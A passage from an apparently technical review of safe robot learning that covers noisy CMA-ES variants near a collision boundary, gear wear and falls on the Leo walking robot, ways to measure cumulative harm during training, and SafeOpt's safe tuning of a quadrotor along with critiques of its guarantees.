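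But the arm has to carry out those trials, and five repeats at 1.01 m cause 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 collisions on average to learn that the sample is bad. Engineers could reduce this to just under one by rejecting a sample at its first collision, if the robot can detect the collision and survive it.

Repeats also use up trials that could have gone into new samples. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, study this trade-off. A budget that pays for 100 rounds of single trials pays for only 20 if every sample gets five. The chance of putting two samples in the wrong order after k trials each is at most

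exp(−kΔ²/(2(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

where Δ is the true gap between their scores and σ₁ and σ₂ measure the noise in each. This formula assumes that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian. Halving the gap makes the search need four times as many trials for the same reliability. The gaps are usually small around the cut-off between selected and rejected samples, and they shrink further as the search narrows.

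Whether repeating trials makes the search safer depends on whether collisions are counted per round or per trial. In the search with equal weights and a spread of 0.5 cm, when each sample gets five trials instead of one, the mean settles at about 0.983 m instead of just under 1.00 m, and 9% of trials collide instead of 43%. But a round then has 320 trials instead of 64, so it still causes about 29 collisions, compared with 28 before. For the same total number of trials, repeating reduces collisions by almost four fifths but allows only a fifth as many updates. The final solution is much better with repeated trials in either comparison.

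Wang and Lu make the ranking less abrupt instead of repeating trials. They use mostly the noise seen in earlier rounds to estimate how likely each sample is to get each rank, then give the sample the average of the corresponding weights. When a short test shows that the ranking is already stable, the method switches back to ordinary CMA-ES. On 30 noisy test functions and six other tasks, it won 86% of comparisons against ten repeats per sample and 79% against five. It won only 54% against ordinary CMA-ES, so most of its advantage over the repeated-trial methods came from running each sample once.

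These comparisons measure only the quality of the final recommended point. Wang and Lu also prove that their weights leave the average update unchanged and reduce only its scatter. In the hole, the sample at 1.01 m would get about a quarter of a selected sample's weight every time, instead of the full weight one time in four. For a given spread, the mean would therefore settle at the same depth and the arm would collide just as often.

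### Extra trials only where the ranking is uncertain

Repeating every trial is wasteful if most samples are easy to tell apart. Nikolaus Hansen and three colleagues therefore added uncertainty handling to CMA-ES in 2009, in work on controlling combustion. Their method, UH-CMA-ES, re-evaluates samples during the search and adjusts the number of evaluations according to how uncertain the ranking is. Wang and Lu's method won 77% of comparisons against it, which again judged only the final point.

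Racing is a related idea, which Heidrich-Meisner and Igel applied to policy search in 2009. Each sample gets a confidence interval for its expected fitness. Samples whose intervals place them clearly inside or outside the best group stop running, and only the undecided ones get more trials. One version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval of

average ± R·√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

after n trials, where R is the range of possible scores and δ is the accepted chance of error.

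In the hole, scores span about 1.9 points. With δ at 5%, the intervals for 0.97 m and 1.01 m would typically stop overlapping only after 14 trials of each, by which time the deeper sample would have collided about ten times. A full race needs stricter intervals because it compares many samples at once. The inequality needs many trials because it holds for any distribution of scores within the range.

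Both methods give extra trials to samples whose rank is uncertain. Near a cliff, these are often the dangerous samples, because their scores switch between very good and very bad. A sample that stops well short of the bottom gets the same score every time. If it clearly ranks too low, it leaves the race early, and the samples that remain include those that sometimes crash.

Martin and Collins (2026), in *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, point out another cost of going back to an earlier sample. A robot may need its workspace reset, and a person wearing a powered exoskeleton needs minutes to settle after every change of setting. Their method, AS-CMA, tests each sample only once and decides beforehand how long the test should last. It allows a measurement error of

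ε = k·d/(√2·β·y)

where d is the distance to the nearest other sample in the batch, k is how fast the cost changes with distance, y is the average cost and β is the desired ratio of signal to noise. At the recommended β of 1.3, the method aims for about a 90% chance of ordering a sample and its neighbour correctly. Samples that lie close together on gentle ground get longer tests.

Martin and Collins compared AS-CMA with ordinary CMA-ES on four simulated problems, using noise based on measurements of people's energy use while walking. In that data, the error falls from 34% for a half-minute test to 0.4% for a test of five and a half minutes. AS-CMA converged in 98% of runs, 24–65% faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed test length. In a laboratory trial with an ankle exoskeleton, it behaved as they expected.

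Longer tests help when the noise changes during the test, as in breath measurements. But the hole's depth is fixed within an episode, so holding the arm at the bottom for longer would give no new information about other depths. That would require a new episode, which could end in a collision.

### Smaller steps and tests of agreement

Other variants of CMA-ES change how it learns from noisy rankings. LRA-CMA-ES, which Nomura and colleagues published in 2025, takes smaller steps when the updates look noisy. In Wang and Lu's experiments, it could reduce the learning rate of the mean to about 0.04, so the mean moved only 4% of the usual distance. An earlier variant, PSA-CMA-ES, draws more samples per round instead.

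Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch averages over more trials, but that average uses the trials' ranks. In the hole, either change would make the mean's path steadier, but for a given spread the mean would settle in the same place. A lower learning rate would at least delay its arrival at the bottom, giving an engineer watching the collisions more time to stop the search.

*Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) also notes that adapting the learning rate or batch size may be unreliable when noise is multiplicative, meaning that it grows with the score. This concern led Uchida and colleagues to design RA-CMA-ES in 2024. The algorithm splits the repeated evaluations into two groups, computes an update from each and checks whether the two updates point the same way. If they agree poorly, it runs more repeats in later rounds.

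RA-CMA-ES averages scores before ranking them, so it can correct the bias in the hole. But the groups are most likely to disagree where some trials crash and others don't, and more repeats there mean more crashes. The agreement test depends only on the direction of the update, not on how many trials were unsafe.

### Clipping extreme scores

When an algorithm uses the actual scores instead of a ranking, a single extreme score can distort its surrogate. Hüttenrauch and Neumann therefore offer two ways to normalise the scores for CAS-MORE. Standard normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Robust normalisation does the same, then treats any score more than three standard deviations from the average as an outlier. If the remaining scores still have heavy tails, it repeats both steps on them. Finally, it replaces each outlier with the highest or lowest of the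 remaining scores.

Clipping protects the surrogate from a faulty reading, but it also weakens the pressure to avoid real crashes once they become rare. Suppose every crash gets the same large penalty and the other scores are close together. If a share f of the samples crash, their scores lie √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations below the average. This exceeds the cutoff of three when f is below 10%, so in a batch of 64 the method clips the crashes if there are six or fewer, but not if there are seven or more. A clipped crash counts no more than the worst ordinary trial, whether the penalty was 100 points or 10,000.

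The preprint shows a small effect of this kind. In the noisy hole task, robust normalisation led to faster learning and a more aggressive mean than standard normalisation, but also to a slightly higher collision rate and slightly lower expected fitness. It was also slightly worse in table tennis, because poor strokes counted less against a sample.

But the full penalty can stop the arm from learning the task at all. In a separate test, Hüttenrauch and Neumann scored the arm on its squared distance from the bottom of the hole, minus a large penalty for touching the ground. The arm stayed near the entrance with standard normalisation and learned to reach inside only with robust normalisation, so some softening of the penalty may be necessary. The journal version's main experiments used standard normalisation, because clipping was unnecessary with 64 samples per round and no large outliers in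 the scores.

### Robust regression and real crashes

Robust regression goes further than clipping and can ignore a large share of the scores. Choromanski, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, use it to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. They try many small changes to the policy parameters, record how much each one changes the score, and look for the gradient that best fits these differences in score.

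Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, so one huge error can dominate the fit. Choromanski and colleagues minimise the sum of absolute errors instead. They prove that, for smooth functions and with enough trials, this method very probably recovers an accurate gradient even if up to 23% of the scores are arbitrarily wrong, provided the rest are nearly exact.

In simulated control tasks with 20% of the scores corrupted, the RBO method usually did better than the other methods tested. On a two-legged walker it reached a median reward of 2,230, compared with 172 for ARS, another evolution strategy. On one version of a running task the two were almost equal, at 4,220 for RBO and 4,205 for ARS. RBO also did better than ARS at training a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, with 20% or 25% of the measurements corrupted. Without noise, they performed similarly.

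These results include reward but not the number of falls or collisions, so they don't show whether the robot moved more safely during training. One theoretical concern is that the regression cannot distinguish a corrupted score from a correct score for a disastrous trial.

In the earlier example with a fixed depth of 1 m and the mean at 0.97 m, about 16% of samples hit the bottom, within the 23% RBO can tolerate. The other 84% lie on a straight line, with the score rising by 0.01 points per centimetre. For a large batch, minimising the absolute errors gives exactly that slope, as if no sample had collided, and would do so even if each collision scored −1,000. The least-squares fit, by contrast, moved the mean away from the bottom.

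Ignoring an extreme score is right if a sensor failed, but wrong if the arm hit something. Engineers can record collisions separately, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do for safety constraints, so that the regression can discard an extreme score without losing the evidence of a crash. However, the force or distance readings used to detect collisions can be noisy too.

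## The walking robot Leo and how damage during learning is measured

A robot can damage itself while learning, even without hitting anything, because its gears wear out. The wear may not appear in any score or sensor reading until a tooth breaks. Engineers at Delft University of Technology built Leo, a two-legged robot, to learn walking by trial and error. In the early 2010s, they found that its gearboxes lasted about five minutes when it learned from scratch.

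*Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) compared nine ways of exploring on a simulated Leo, because tests on the real robot would have kept breaking it. It measured gear wear and falls separately, and found that the method that caused the least gear wear made the robot fall more often.

### Why the gears broke

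Leo's designers expected rough treatment, so they fitted the robot with foam pads on the body, rubber bands under the feet and elastic couplings that soften impacts between the motors and the limbs (Meijdam, 2013, *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*). Leo could walk for more than eight hours with a preprogrammed controller, but when it was improving a gait it already had, something broke about every half hour.

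Leo learns with a step-based method. Thirty times a second, it chooses one of seven voltages between −10.7 and +10.7 V for each of three motors. The SARSA algorithm estimates how much reward each choice will bring. Early in learning, these estimates are almost random, so the voltage can jump from full forward to full reverse in a thirtieth of a second.

These jumps are hard on the gears because the teeth do not fit together perfectly. The gap between them, called backlash, is about 0.01 radians (just over half a degree) in Leo's gearboxes. When the torque changes direction, the teeth lose contact, the motor speeds up across the gap, and the teeth collide on the other side. The gear that usually fails is the last one in the gearbox, which has 45 aluminium teeth.

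### The fatigue formula

Meijdam estimated how much of a gear's life each of these blows uses up. The peak torque on the gear is about

T_peak = T + √(T² + 2Tbk)

where T is the motor's torque, b is the backlash angle and k is the stiffness of the elastic coupling. Without any backlash, the peak would be 2T, because a torque that arrives suddenly makes the coupling overshoot. The gap makes the blow harder.

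A standard fatigue curve for aluminium then gives N, the number of such blows a tooth can take before it breaks. N falls steeply as the blows get harder, and doubling the peak torque makes it about 14 times smaller. The total fatigue is

J = Σ 1/(45·Nₖ)

with one term for each torque reversal k. The 45 is there because the teeth are assumed to share the blows equally. When J reaches 1, the formula predicts a broken gear. If learning continues with replacement gears, the final value of J is roughly the number of gears the robot has used up.

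With Meijdam's values for a hip joint, a reversal at full voltage produces a peak of about 5.8 Nm and uses up 1/1,500 of a gear's life. A motor that reversed at full voltage at every step would break a gear after 1,500 steps, or 50 seconds. A reversal at a third of full voltage produces about 2.4 Nm and uses up 1/46,000 of a gear's life.

J leaves out falls and hard footsteps, so Koryakovskiy and colleagues also counted how often the simulated robot fell.

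### How the methods choose a voltage

The greedy method always takes the voltage with the highest estimated value. The ε-greedy method does the same in 95% of steps and picks a voltage at random in the other 5%.

OU, short for Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, adds noise to the best voltage at every step. Each noise value is the previous one, pulled slightly towards zero, plus a small random change. With the settings for Leo, the noise takes about 1,000 steps, or half a minute, to fade, so it acts like a slowly drifting push on the motor.

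Meijdam invented PADA (previous action-dependent action), which restricts each motor to its previous voltage or one of the two neighbouring values, 3.57 V higher or lower. Going from full forward to full reverse then takes six steps instead of one, or 0.2 seconds. Because the voltage passes through the small values on the way, the gear teeth meet again at a third of full voltage.

OU-PADA adds OU noise to the best voltage that PADA allows. The other four methods are variations on these. For example, PADA-2 lets the voltage move by up to two values per step, and ε-OU adds OU noise in only 5% of steps.

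### Fewer broken gears, more falls

The table shows averages over 50 simulated runs for five of the nine methods. The return measures how well Leo walks, with rewards for speed and low energy use.

| Method | Return | Falls | Fatigue J | Predicted minutes to first broken gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,908 | 1,984 | 68.7 | 4.4 |
| ε-greedy | 2,109 | 3,529 | 79.1 | 4.4 |
| PADA | 1,824 | 5,099 | 1.9 | 339 |
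| OU | 3,501 | 15,919 | 58.3 | 5.2 |
| OU-PADA | 2,811 | 12,435 | 2.9 | 378 |

OU has by far the highest return, so anyone who judged the methods by return alone would choose it, but it also causes the most falls. Over the about 30,000 seconds covered by the learning curves, the robot fell about once every two seconds with OU and once every 15 seconds with the greedy method.

PADA reduced fatigue from about 79 broken gears under ε-greedy to about two, but it added 1,570 falls. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot about to fall may need to reverse a motor immediately, which PADA prevents. Their results for PADA-2, which has a little more freedom to change the voltage, support this explanation. Falls dropped to 2,962, while fatigue rose to only 4.9 broken gears. PADA-2 therefore caused less of both kinds of damage than ε-greedy, with a slightly lower return.

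The falls under OU seem to have a different cause, which is that the drifting noise acts at every step and keeps pushing the robot off balance. Occasional drifting pushes do little harm. When the same noise acted in only 5% of steps, in ε-OU, the robot fell 2,098 times, about 40% less than with ε-greedy, while fatigue and return were about the same.

The greedy method wears out 69 gears without adding any random actions, so most of the fatigue must come from the algorithm's own choices jumping between voltages. Some of this jumping remains after learning. When the robot then ran only its best actions, the formula predicted a broken gear after 12 minutes for ε-greedy and almost 12 hours for PADA. The return did not reflect this difference because it contains no penalty for gear wear.

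Two sentences in the study contradict its results. One describes PADA as dramatically reducing the mean time between failures, but the table shows an increase from about 4 minutes to 339. The other places OU-PADA just behind the greedy method in avoiding falls, although the robot fell six times as often with OU-PADA.

### How far to trust the count of broken gears

Meijdam tested the formula on real gearboxes. He attached them to a pendulum with about the same inertia as Leo's leg and fed three of them random voltages. They broke after 12,180 seconds on average, or nearly three and a half hours. Two others received voltages that could change only a little at each step. Both were still working when he stopped them after 17 hours.

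Limiting the changes clearly made the gears last longer. But the formula's best prediction for the random voltages was 298 seconds, and the gears lasted about 40 times as long. The test used a higher voltage and a stiffer coupling than Leo's hip, which should have broken the gears sooner than on the robot. Meijdam concluded that random motion explains only a small part of why Leo lasted only five minutes. Falls and footsteps may explain more, though he allows that the test may not have represented learning from scratch.

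Koryakovskiy and colleagues cite his thesis when they attribute the five minutes to large, rapidly changing torques. Their simulated 4.4 minutes for ε-greedy seems to match the real robot well, but this is probably a coincidence, because the error on the test bench was a factor of 40.

The error affects how gear fatigue and falls compare. According to the formula, PADA saves one gear for every 20 extra falls compared with ε-greedy. If the formula overestimates fatigue by a factor of 40, PADA saves only one gear for every 800 extra falls. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking methods by gear wear than for deciding how many extra falls are acceptable to save a gear.

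Meijdam also found a way to use PADA without losing performance. In his simulations, Leo learned with PADA for about two hours and then switched to ordinary SARSA. The predicted time until a gear broke rose from 362 to 39,000 seconds, while the final return stayed about the same. He saw no clear difference in falls, but he ran only 15 trials.

### Smoother exploration on real robots

Rapid changes can damage parts other than gears. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tried ordinary step-by-step noise on a humanoid robot's neck, which is moved by four tendons. They had to stop early because the rapid commands made the tendons rub against their bearings and would have broken the tendons.

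Their alternative, called gSDE, makes the noise depend on the robot's state:

action = μ(s) + ε(s)

Here s is the state, μ is the current policy and ε is a randomly drawn function. While ε stays fixed, the robot deviates from μ in the same way whenever it returns to the same state. Because its state usually changes gradually, the noise does too. The algorithm draws a new ε every n steps. If n = 1, this is ordinary noise, and if n is the length of the episode, the same ε applies throughout.

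With gSDE, the neck learned to reach target poses in two hours. Its average errors were 2.7 mm and 2.9 degrees, compared with 1.3 mm and 2.9 degrees for a controller built from a model of the neck. When Raffin and colleagues instead smoothed ordinary noise with a filter, the neck learned about equally well, but the finished controller was almost twice as jittery. They also used gSDE to train two other real robots: a four-legged walker in about eight hours and a model car in less than half an hour.

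van Hoof, Tanneberg and Peters, in *Generalized Exploration in Policy Search*, blend step-based and episodic exploration in another way. They let the policy parameters drift during an episode:

θ(new) = (1 − β)·θ(old) + β·θ̃

where θ̃ is a fresh random sample. With β = 1 the parameters are new at every step, and with β = 0 they stay fixed for the whole episode. Averaging would normally shrink the spread, so the method draws θ̃ from a Gaussian whose variance is 2/β − 1 times larger. The overall spread then stays the same for any β above zero, and only the speed of the changes differs.

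In the largest recent comparison, *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated robot hand 6,000 times with noise of different "colours". White noise is independent at every step, pink noise varies more slowly, and red noise is the smoothest. The study measured the jerk of the commands, which is high when they keep changing direction. With red noise, the jerk was 32% of its value with white noise, and the robots ended up equally successful. Using red noise only towards the end of training still cut the jerk by 40–50%.

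Red noise also beat gSDE, which had a jerk of 0.44 times the white-noise value and learned more slowly. But López and Cruz drew a new exploration function for gSDE only once per episode. In the simulations by Raffin and colleagues, drawing one every eight steps gave better returns on all four tasks, so the comparison may not show gSDE at its best.

Smooth movements can still be dangerous. When López and Cruz moved the arm with noise alone, red noise carried the gripper up to 61 cm from its starting point on average, compared with 25 cm for white noise. This helps the arm discover more, but also brings it closer to the edge of its workspace and anything there. López and Cruz do not report collisions. On Leo, OU noise, which is also smooth, caused eight times as many falls as the greedy method.

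### Would sturdier hardware solve the problem?

Koryakovskiy and colleagues say that hardened steel gears would withstand torque reversals better than Leo's did. For a robot with strong gears that can also survive crashes, they recommend OU or OU-PADA because of their high returns. But these two methods had the most falls, so stronger gears would be enough only if the rest of the robot could withstand more than 12,000 falls.

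Strengthening one part of a robot can move the failure to another part. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that learns video games by moving a real joystick. The plastic gears in its motors wore out, so they switched to metal ones. Then a plastic connector broke, and they replaced that with metal too. The joystick wore out next, although people use the same model for years.

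The cause was jerky movement, which Javed and colleagues fixed in software. They retuned the motor controller to move more smoothly and added a reflex that stops a motor and briefly cuts its torque if the current exceeds 1.2 amperes. The machine needed both metal gears and these gentler movements, and it then ran for weeks with the same joystick. In one set of experiments, it learned six games over about 145 hours without human help.

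*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot designed specifically to tolerate exploration. Its metal-geared motors are large for its size, and its joints cannot move far enough for the legs to hit each other. The robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with two very different algorithms.

Even so, parts broke during development. The feet wore down, covers and leg housings cracked, and a leg snapped during a learning trial. The robot was running again within ten minutes because its parts are 3D-printed and easy to replace. For a cheap robot, quick repairs may be a better goal than unbreakable parts. Lupu and colleagues also shortened the phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly to reduce the risk of damage.

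Soft materials can also help. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), a soft robot learned a balancing task entirely on hardware, in a single episode. Halfway through some training sessions, the researchers buckled half of its actuators or broke them with a bolt cutter. The robot learned almost as well as it did without the damage. But soft robots usually work within a limited range of movement, where their behaviour is easier to control.

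Compliance can also make learning harder. Leo's elastic couplings protect its gears, but they let a limb move slightly without the motor. The sensors measure only the motor, so the algorithm chooses voltages without knowing exactly where the limbs are. Meijdam describes this as a deliberate sacrifice, because preventing gear damage was more important.

Sturdy hardware mainly protects the robot. A strong arm can still break what it touches or press too hard on a person, and a heavy four-legged robot can damage itself in a fall. Engineers therefore need to measure harm during learning even if the robot survives.

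### Adding up the harm

The simplest measure is the number of failures per batch, which shows whether a search is getting safer. The cumulative number of failures indicates how much damage the robot has taken over the whole search.

Suppose two searches each run 100 batches of 64 episodes. The first has ten failures in each of its first ten batches and none afterwards. The second has one failure in every batch. Both end with 100 failures, but only the first has become safer. But if a robot can survive only 20 failures, the first search destroys it in the third batch and the second does in the 21st.

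Another option is to divide the total harm by the length of training. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, records a cost whenever the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area. The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the total number of time steps. It includes unsafe actions from early in training, which a test of the finished policy would miss.

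A cost rate makes training runs of different lengths easier to compare, but a search can lower its rate by continuing to train after it has become safe, which doesn't undo any earlier damage. Reports should therefore give the total cost alongside the rate.

These measures treat all failures alike unless the cost reflects severity. With OU, Leo took higher steps and moved its foot faster. Just before the heel hit the ground, the swinging leg moved at 0.87 m/s on average, compared with 0.66 m/s for ε-greedy. For the same moving mass, each impact would have about 74% more energy. Neither J nor the number of falls would show this difference, though the figures come from only five runs per method and their ranges overlap.

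Severity can be included by adding up how far each episode goes beyond a limit. The sum must not allow safe episodes to cancel unsafe ones. Suppose the limit on contact force is 50 N and four episodes reach 30, 35, 40 and 80 N. Their average is about 46 N, which looks safe. Adding the differences from the limit gives −20 − 15 − 10 + 30 = −15, which also looks safe. A better measure is

V = Σ max(0, force − limit)

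Each safe episode then contributes zero, and V is 30 N. Three gentle episodes cannot undo the damage from the fourth.

J works in the same way. Every torque reversal adds a positive amount, harder blows add more, and smooth walking never reduces the total. But J is based on a physical model of how gears break, whereas V is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to the excess force. Ten episodes that each exceed the limit by 3 N also give a V of 30 N, although they might do no damage. Reporting the number of violations and the worst one alongside V makes these cases easy to tell apart.

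### What a batch without failures can prove

Rare failures are hard to measure because a batch contains so few episodes. If each of 64 episodes has a 1% chance of failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

So a failure rate that sounds low still leads to at least one failure in almost half of all batches. Over ten batches, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99%.

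The opposite mistake is to see no failures and conclude that the search is safe. The chance of no failures in 64 episodes is (1 − p)⁶⁴, where p is the true failure rate. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046

If a batch of 64 episodes has no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence, which would average about three failures per batch. With one failure in 64 episodes, the observed rate is 1.6%, but the upper limit is about 7.2%.

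It takes 299 consecutive episodes without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At ten seconds per episode, 3,000 episodes would keep a real robot moving for more than eight hours.

The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. During learning, the search distribution changes after every batch, so five batches without a failure do not prove that the sixth will be safe. Pooling the five gives an upper limit of about 0.9% for their average failure rate, but the next batch could have a much higher rate if the mean has been moving towards a region where failures are common. Engineers can get a valid limit for one distribution by freezing it and running more episodes, though this adds wear and risk.

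## A quadrotor tuned by trying only parameters believed safe

If one crash could destroy a robot, researchers can't run hundreds of trials to measure its failure rate, so they need a check before each trial. Sui and three colleagues introduced an algorithm for this, SafeOpt, in 2015. It fits a Gaussian process and lets the robot try a setting of its policy parameters only if the Gaussian process's pessimistic estimate for that setting is above a safety limit. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to apply SafeOpt to a real robot, a small drone with four rotors, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*.

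CMA-ES and CAS-MORE draw a batch of samples from a search distribution and find out afterwards which ones failed. SafeOpt chooses one sample at a time without a search distribution, so it has no mean that could perform well while individual samples fail. The safety of each sample still depends on the accuracy of SafeOpt's model.

### How the safe set grows

SafeOpt needs at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe. It can perform poorly, and they can often find one in simulation or from experience. From there the algorithm builds a safe set, which contains every setting x with

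μ(x) − β·σ(x) ≥ limit

Here μ is the model's prediction, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the degree of caution. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2.

Suppose there is one parameter, and scores are measured from the safety limit, so anything below zero is unsafe. The kernel is the one from the first section with s = 1 and l = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot tries x = 0 and scores 1. The pessimistic estimate is then above zero for every setting up to 0.46 away. If the robot next tries x = 0.45 and scores 1 again, the safe set extends to about x = 1.0. Each safe trial near the edge lets the robot try a setting further out.

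SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of safe settings. The first contains settings that might be the best, because their optimistic estimate is at least as high as the highest pessimistic estimate. The second contains settings that might enlarge the safe set. To find these, the software calculates whether any new settings would count as safe if a trial returned the tested setting's optimistic estimate. The robot then tries whichever setting in the two groups has the widest interval. Early on, this is usually one near the edge of the safe set.

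When the search ends, SafeOpt recommends the setting with the highest pessimistic estimate. This partly protects against lucky scores, because the interval is still wide after a single good trial.

### Thirty flights

The drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre sideways and settle within five seconds. Overhead cameras tracked it. SafeOpt tuned two numbers, called gains, which set how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from the target and to its own speed. The score penalised distance from the target, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort.

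Each of the two gains could take 100 values between −0.6 and 0.1, which gives 10,000 combinations. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included some that would have crashed the drone. The search started with both gains at −0.4, which gave stable but poor flight. The safety limit has to be slightly below the starting performance, because otherwise no neighbouring setting could qualify as safe.

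None of the settings tried in 30 flights fell below the limit. The first three settings were close together, while the model learned about the area around the start. The next ones spread out to the edges of the safe set, and later ones concentrated around the best gains. The drone ended up with a fast, smooth response. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths and do not give a percentage.

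They also worked out that ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model without the safety check, would have started with both gains at 0.1. The model is most uncertain at that corner of the parameter range, and the drone would have been unstable there.

Thirty flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, by the calculation at the end of the previous section. The flights show that the method can work on a real drone, but the case for its safety depends mainly on the mathematics.

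### A good score that ended in a crash

In the first experiment, a flight counted as unsafe if its score was too low. That worked because the score included rotation and control effort. In the later version of the method, Berkenkamp and colleagues show what can happen when the score leaves them out.

They gave the drone a different controller, again with two parameters: a time constant and a damping ratio. A smaller time constant makes the drone more aggressive, while the damping ratio restrains it. The score was now just the average position error. With a limit on that score alone, SafeOpt moved from a time constant of 0.9 to values as low as 0.3. These settings should have made the drone follow the target more closely, but they also amplified measurement noise, and the search ended in a serious crash.

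Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second constraint, which required the drone's peak rotation speed to stay below 0.5 radians per second. The algorithm models peak rotation speed with a separate Gaussian process and allows a trial only if the pessimistic estimate for every constraint satisfies it. This time the search stopped before it violated a constraint. It found settings with more damping, which allowed a slightly shorter time constant without the violent rotation.

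With separate models, a small position error cannot make up for dangerous rotation. But the engineers still have to think of the right constraint, and here they did so only after a crash.

The drone then flew a circle with a radius of one metre at 1 m/s. Its average position error could not exceed 0.2 m, and the rotation speed limit was unchanged. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added flight speed to the model as a context, a variable that affects the result but is not chosen by the search. The model could then use data from slow flights to predict which settings would be safe at slightly higher speeds. This let the drone work up to 1.8 m/s within the limits. The best controller at that speed was less aggressive than the best one at 1 m/s, so reusing the slow-flight settings would have been a mistake.

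### Noise in the safety measurements

Noise widens the confidence interval, so fewer settings qualify as safe. In the one-parameter example, noise of 0.1 allows settings up to 0.46 away from the first one tried. With noise of 0.3, that distance drops to 0.35. With noise of 0.5, no other setting qualifies, so the robot can only repeat the one the engineers supplied.

The rotation limit on the drone came close to this situation. The drone could hardly complete the manoeuvre at less than 0.4 radians per second, so even a careful flight had a margin of only about 0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues also set the noise to 0.1, and the model's spread to 0.25. With these values, a setting whose measured margin was 0.1 every time would need five flights before its pessimistic estimate rose above zero. In practice, flights with similar settings also help.

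Underestimating the noise is more dangerous. Suppose its true standard deviation is 0.5 and the engineers enter 0.1. After one trial, the model's interval extends only about 0.2 on either side of the reading. In roughly one trial out of three, noise would raise the reading so much that the true value lies below the entire interval. The model would then classify nearby settings as safe based on that one reading.

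SafeOpt assumes that each setting has a fixed true value, which the sensors measure imperfectly. But on the drone, the noise mostly represented small differences in the starting position, which change the flight itself. A guarantee about the true value therefore covers only the average flight. If a setting clears an obstacle by 10 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about 2.3% of its flights will hit it. More trials would make the estimate of the average more certain, but they wouldn't prevent these collisions.

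A larger margin helps. Requiring an average clearance of 15 cm would reduce the collisions to about 0.1% of flights.

### What the guarantee requires

In theory, SafeOpt guarantees with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the engineers choose δ, that every trial in the whole search is safe. The search also gets close to the best setting that it can reach safely. The guarantee holds only if β is large enough, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that practical implementations use a fixed β, usually 2, 3 or 4, instead of calculating it.

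One valid formula is

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

K is the table of kernel values between past trials, here without the added noise, and I is the identity matrix. R limits the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance that the model uses. The determinant grows as the robot tries more varied settings. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a kernel-dependent measure of how large and wiggly the function is.

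In the one-parameter example, with δ at 1%, the second term is about 4.3 after the first trial. If B is 1, β is 5.3, and the safe set reaches only 0.16 from the start instead of 0.46. If B is 10, β is 14.3, and no new setting qualifies as safe. This explains why engineers prefer to fix β at 2.

Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure per trial, not over the whole search. If all 30 trials were at the edge of the safe set, each would have about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50%. Most trials are further inside, so the actual risk is lower, but no one has proved what it is.

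### How often safety failed in tests

Fiedler and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial functions with a true norm of 10. They ran each method 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials in each run. In the table, final performance is on a scale from 0% at the safety limit to 100% at the function's highest point. The last row is LoSBO, the method they propose.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
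|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With β = 2, more than a quarter of runs were unsafe on the worst function, although the average looks tolerable. An engineer with one robot has one unknown function and cannot tell in advance whether it is easy.

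With the correct value of B there were no failures, but almost a third of runs could not start. On a real robot, nobody knows the correct value. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive a number from ordinary engineering knowledge. Setting B very high as a precaution does not help much either, because the search then gets stuck.

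Even with a correct B, SafeOpt can try unsafe settings if the kernel is wrong. It did so again when Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long. They report failures in 12.57% of all runs but 9.43% of runs on the worst function. The average failure rate cannot be higher than the worst function's, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

These percentages do not carry over to the quadrotor, because they come from artificial functions that its behaviour may not resemble. Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt with a fixed β has worked well in practice, but they object to calling it guaranteed. If a robot can survive a few crashes, engineers can adjust β as they go, but SafeOpt is meant for robots that must not crash even once.

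### Safety from a slope limit

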